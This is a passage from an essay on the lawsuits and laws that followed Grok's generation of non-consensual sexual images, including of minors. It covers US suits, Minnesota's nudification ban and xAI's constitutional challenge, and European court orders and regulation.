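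Other suits concern children. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March, saying Grok had turned their photos into child abuse material. The case could test Section 230 (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). By July, five children were suing in a California class action, and two Arkansas families had also sued (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Another proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on the abusive images it had produced (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

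An AI company can hold information that identifies an anonymous creator, according to one plaintiff's allegations. A girl from Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photo of her at 11. xAI reported him to the American clearinghouse in February, but her lawyers say it sent only the original photo. They say it then did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and the IP address, which would have identified him quickly. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes these claims, which no court has tested.

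xAI has also turned on a user. In July it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child abuse material with Grok. Its terms require users to cover the company's losses from their misuse, so it wants Harwood to pay for the suits that his alleged victims bring. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as the company's first such case and notes that other plaintiffs are arguing the opposite.

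If xAI wins, victims lose nothing directly, because its contract with Harwood does not bind them. But xAI can recover only what the user can pay under that contract, and only if it knows who the user is. It would recover nothing from an anonymous creator with a free account, and would itself bear any damages a court ordered it to pay.

In Britain, where Section 230 does not apply, the Labour MP Jess Asato has sued xAI in the High Court over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for images its users make.

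These American rulings have dealt with location, timing and the plaintiffs' names, and none decides whether Section 230 protects Grok. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota legislators acted without waiting for the courts, voting 197 to 1 in spring 2026 to ban nudification tools. The ban took effect on 1 August. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let people use technology that "nudifies" an identifiable person. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that it belongs to that person.

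The state's definition of an intimate part includes the buttocks and inner thigh, so the ban covers many of the bikini pictures that the federal Act does not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

A victim in Minnesota could therefore claim money from the company without finding the user. The state's lawyers defend the ban partly on this ground. They point out that a prosecutor needs a human offender whom the police can identify and a Minnesota court can reach, and they cite testimony that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. They also quote *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, in which the Supreme Court wrote that when too many people infringe for copyright owners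 to pursue each one, "the only practical alternative" may be to sue the distributor.

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment, and its objections fall into several groups:

- **Consent.** The ban covers pictures that the person shown agreed to, or made of themselves.
- **Breadth.** It could cover shirtless men and people in swimwear. xAI's example is a picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker and the former governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.
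- **No exceptions.** It does not exempt political, artistic, scientific or medical pictures.
- **Strict liability.** A company is liable even if it tried in good faith to prevent the picture. xAI calculates that 100,000 such images would cost a company $50 billion.
- **Alternatives.** Minnesota could enforce existing laws against the people who publish the images.

The state mainly replies that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not what people may express. A person can still draw the picture or make it by hand in Photoshop, because the law exempts work that depends on substantial human skill. Ellison's lawyers add that the realism test protects satire, and that a consenting adult who wants a nude photo can take one.

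The reply about publishing answers the last objection well, because laws against publishing come too late for someone whose picture is already circulating. The reply about satire is weaker. A realistic picture can be satire when the scene is plainly absurd, as with the sumo wrestlers, and the state's lawyers have to argue that the ban does not cover such pictures. The reply about consent is also awkward, because it means admitting that the ban forbids a harmless use. The practical justification is that software can't check consent, though the state could have let companies try.

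xAI describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create", which would help it claim immunity under Section 230. The state's lawyers quote the same phrase to argue that xAI isn't speaking and so has no free speech claim of its own. But if Grok merely helps users make their own content, as the state contends, victims in California will find it harder to prove that xAI made the pictures. The state supports this contention with *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a ruling that granted a website immunity under Section 230.

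Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to stop the ban from taking effect, and on 4 September he refused to suspend it during the lawsuit. To win a suspension, xAI had to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Frank found that it had not, mainly because it had waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as writing that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

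The judge did not decide whether Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, along with the state's request to dismiss the suit (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). He also did not rule on whether Grok's pictures are xAI's speech or its users'.

The ban had an effect even before that ruling. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the tool had already changed there. This happened without any victim having to sue or identify anyone. The change also suggests that xAI can switch off the function in one state when the penalty is high enough.

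That victory lasted only until 2 October, when the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the ban on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have doubted the ban's constitutionality, or only wanted to keep things as they were until they could study it.

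The order's reach is also unclear. xAI originally asked Frank to bar enforcement against itself, so the makers of other nudifiers may still be at risk. Ellison is the only defendant, so the order may not prevent a victim from bringing her own suit against xAI, though a judge would probably make her wait for the appeal. If the courts eventually decide that Grok's pictures are the users' information, xAI could also argue that Section 230 overrides the ban regardless of the First Amendment.

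### European courts and regulators

In the Netherlands, Offlimits, an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and X to court. On 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day. xAI's lawyers had argued that nobody could guarantee users would never get around the safeguards. Offlimits showed that the tool could still produce such images shortly before the hearing.

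Because an organisation brought the case, no victim had to appear in court or show the judge her picture, and nobody had to identify any users. However, the order awards victims no money and protects people in only one country. It is also an interim ruling, which the companies can appeal and a judgment after a full trial can replace.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the AI Act's list of forbidden practices to systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers tools built to make such material and general tools offered without reasonable safety measures against it. Fines for forbidden practices reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

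The reference to reasonable measures addresses xAI's complaint about Minnesota, since a company that takes proper precautions would not break the rule just because a user got around them. It also makes the ban harder to enforce, because regulators have to judge the precautions and cannot rely on an image alone. An operator like Clothoff's, whose whole business is digitally undressing people, could not use this defence, but regulators would have to find the operator before they could act against it.

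A victim in Lyon may have a better route to compensation than one in Ohio. The EU's hosting exemption covers information that a user provides, and xAI would have trouble arguing that a user provided a body its own model generated. If Russmedia was a controller of the data in a user's advertisement, a company that turns Marta's beach photo into a nude picture is very likely a controller too. She could bring a data protection claim against the company and leave it to pursue the user.

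Regulators can also act without a victim's suit. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to the network. Ireland's data protection authority began a third in February. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, but victims receive none of the money from its fines or Ofcom's.

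These investigations concern Grok mainly as part of X. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service creates illegal images, because of the way the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. The government promised to change the law. Someone who made Marta's picture in the Grok app and posted it on the image forum would not have used X at all.
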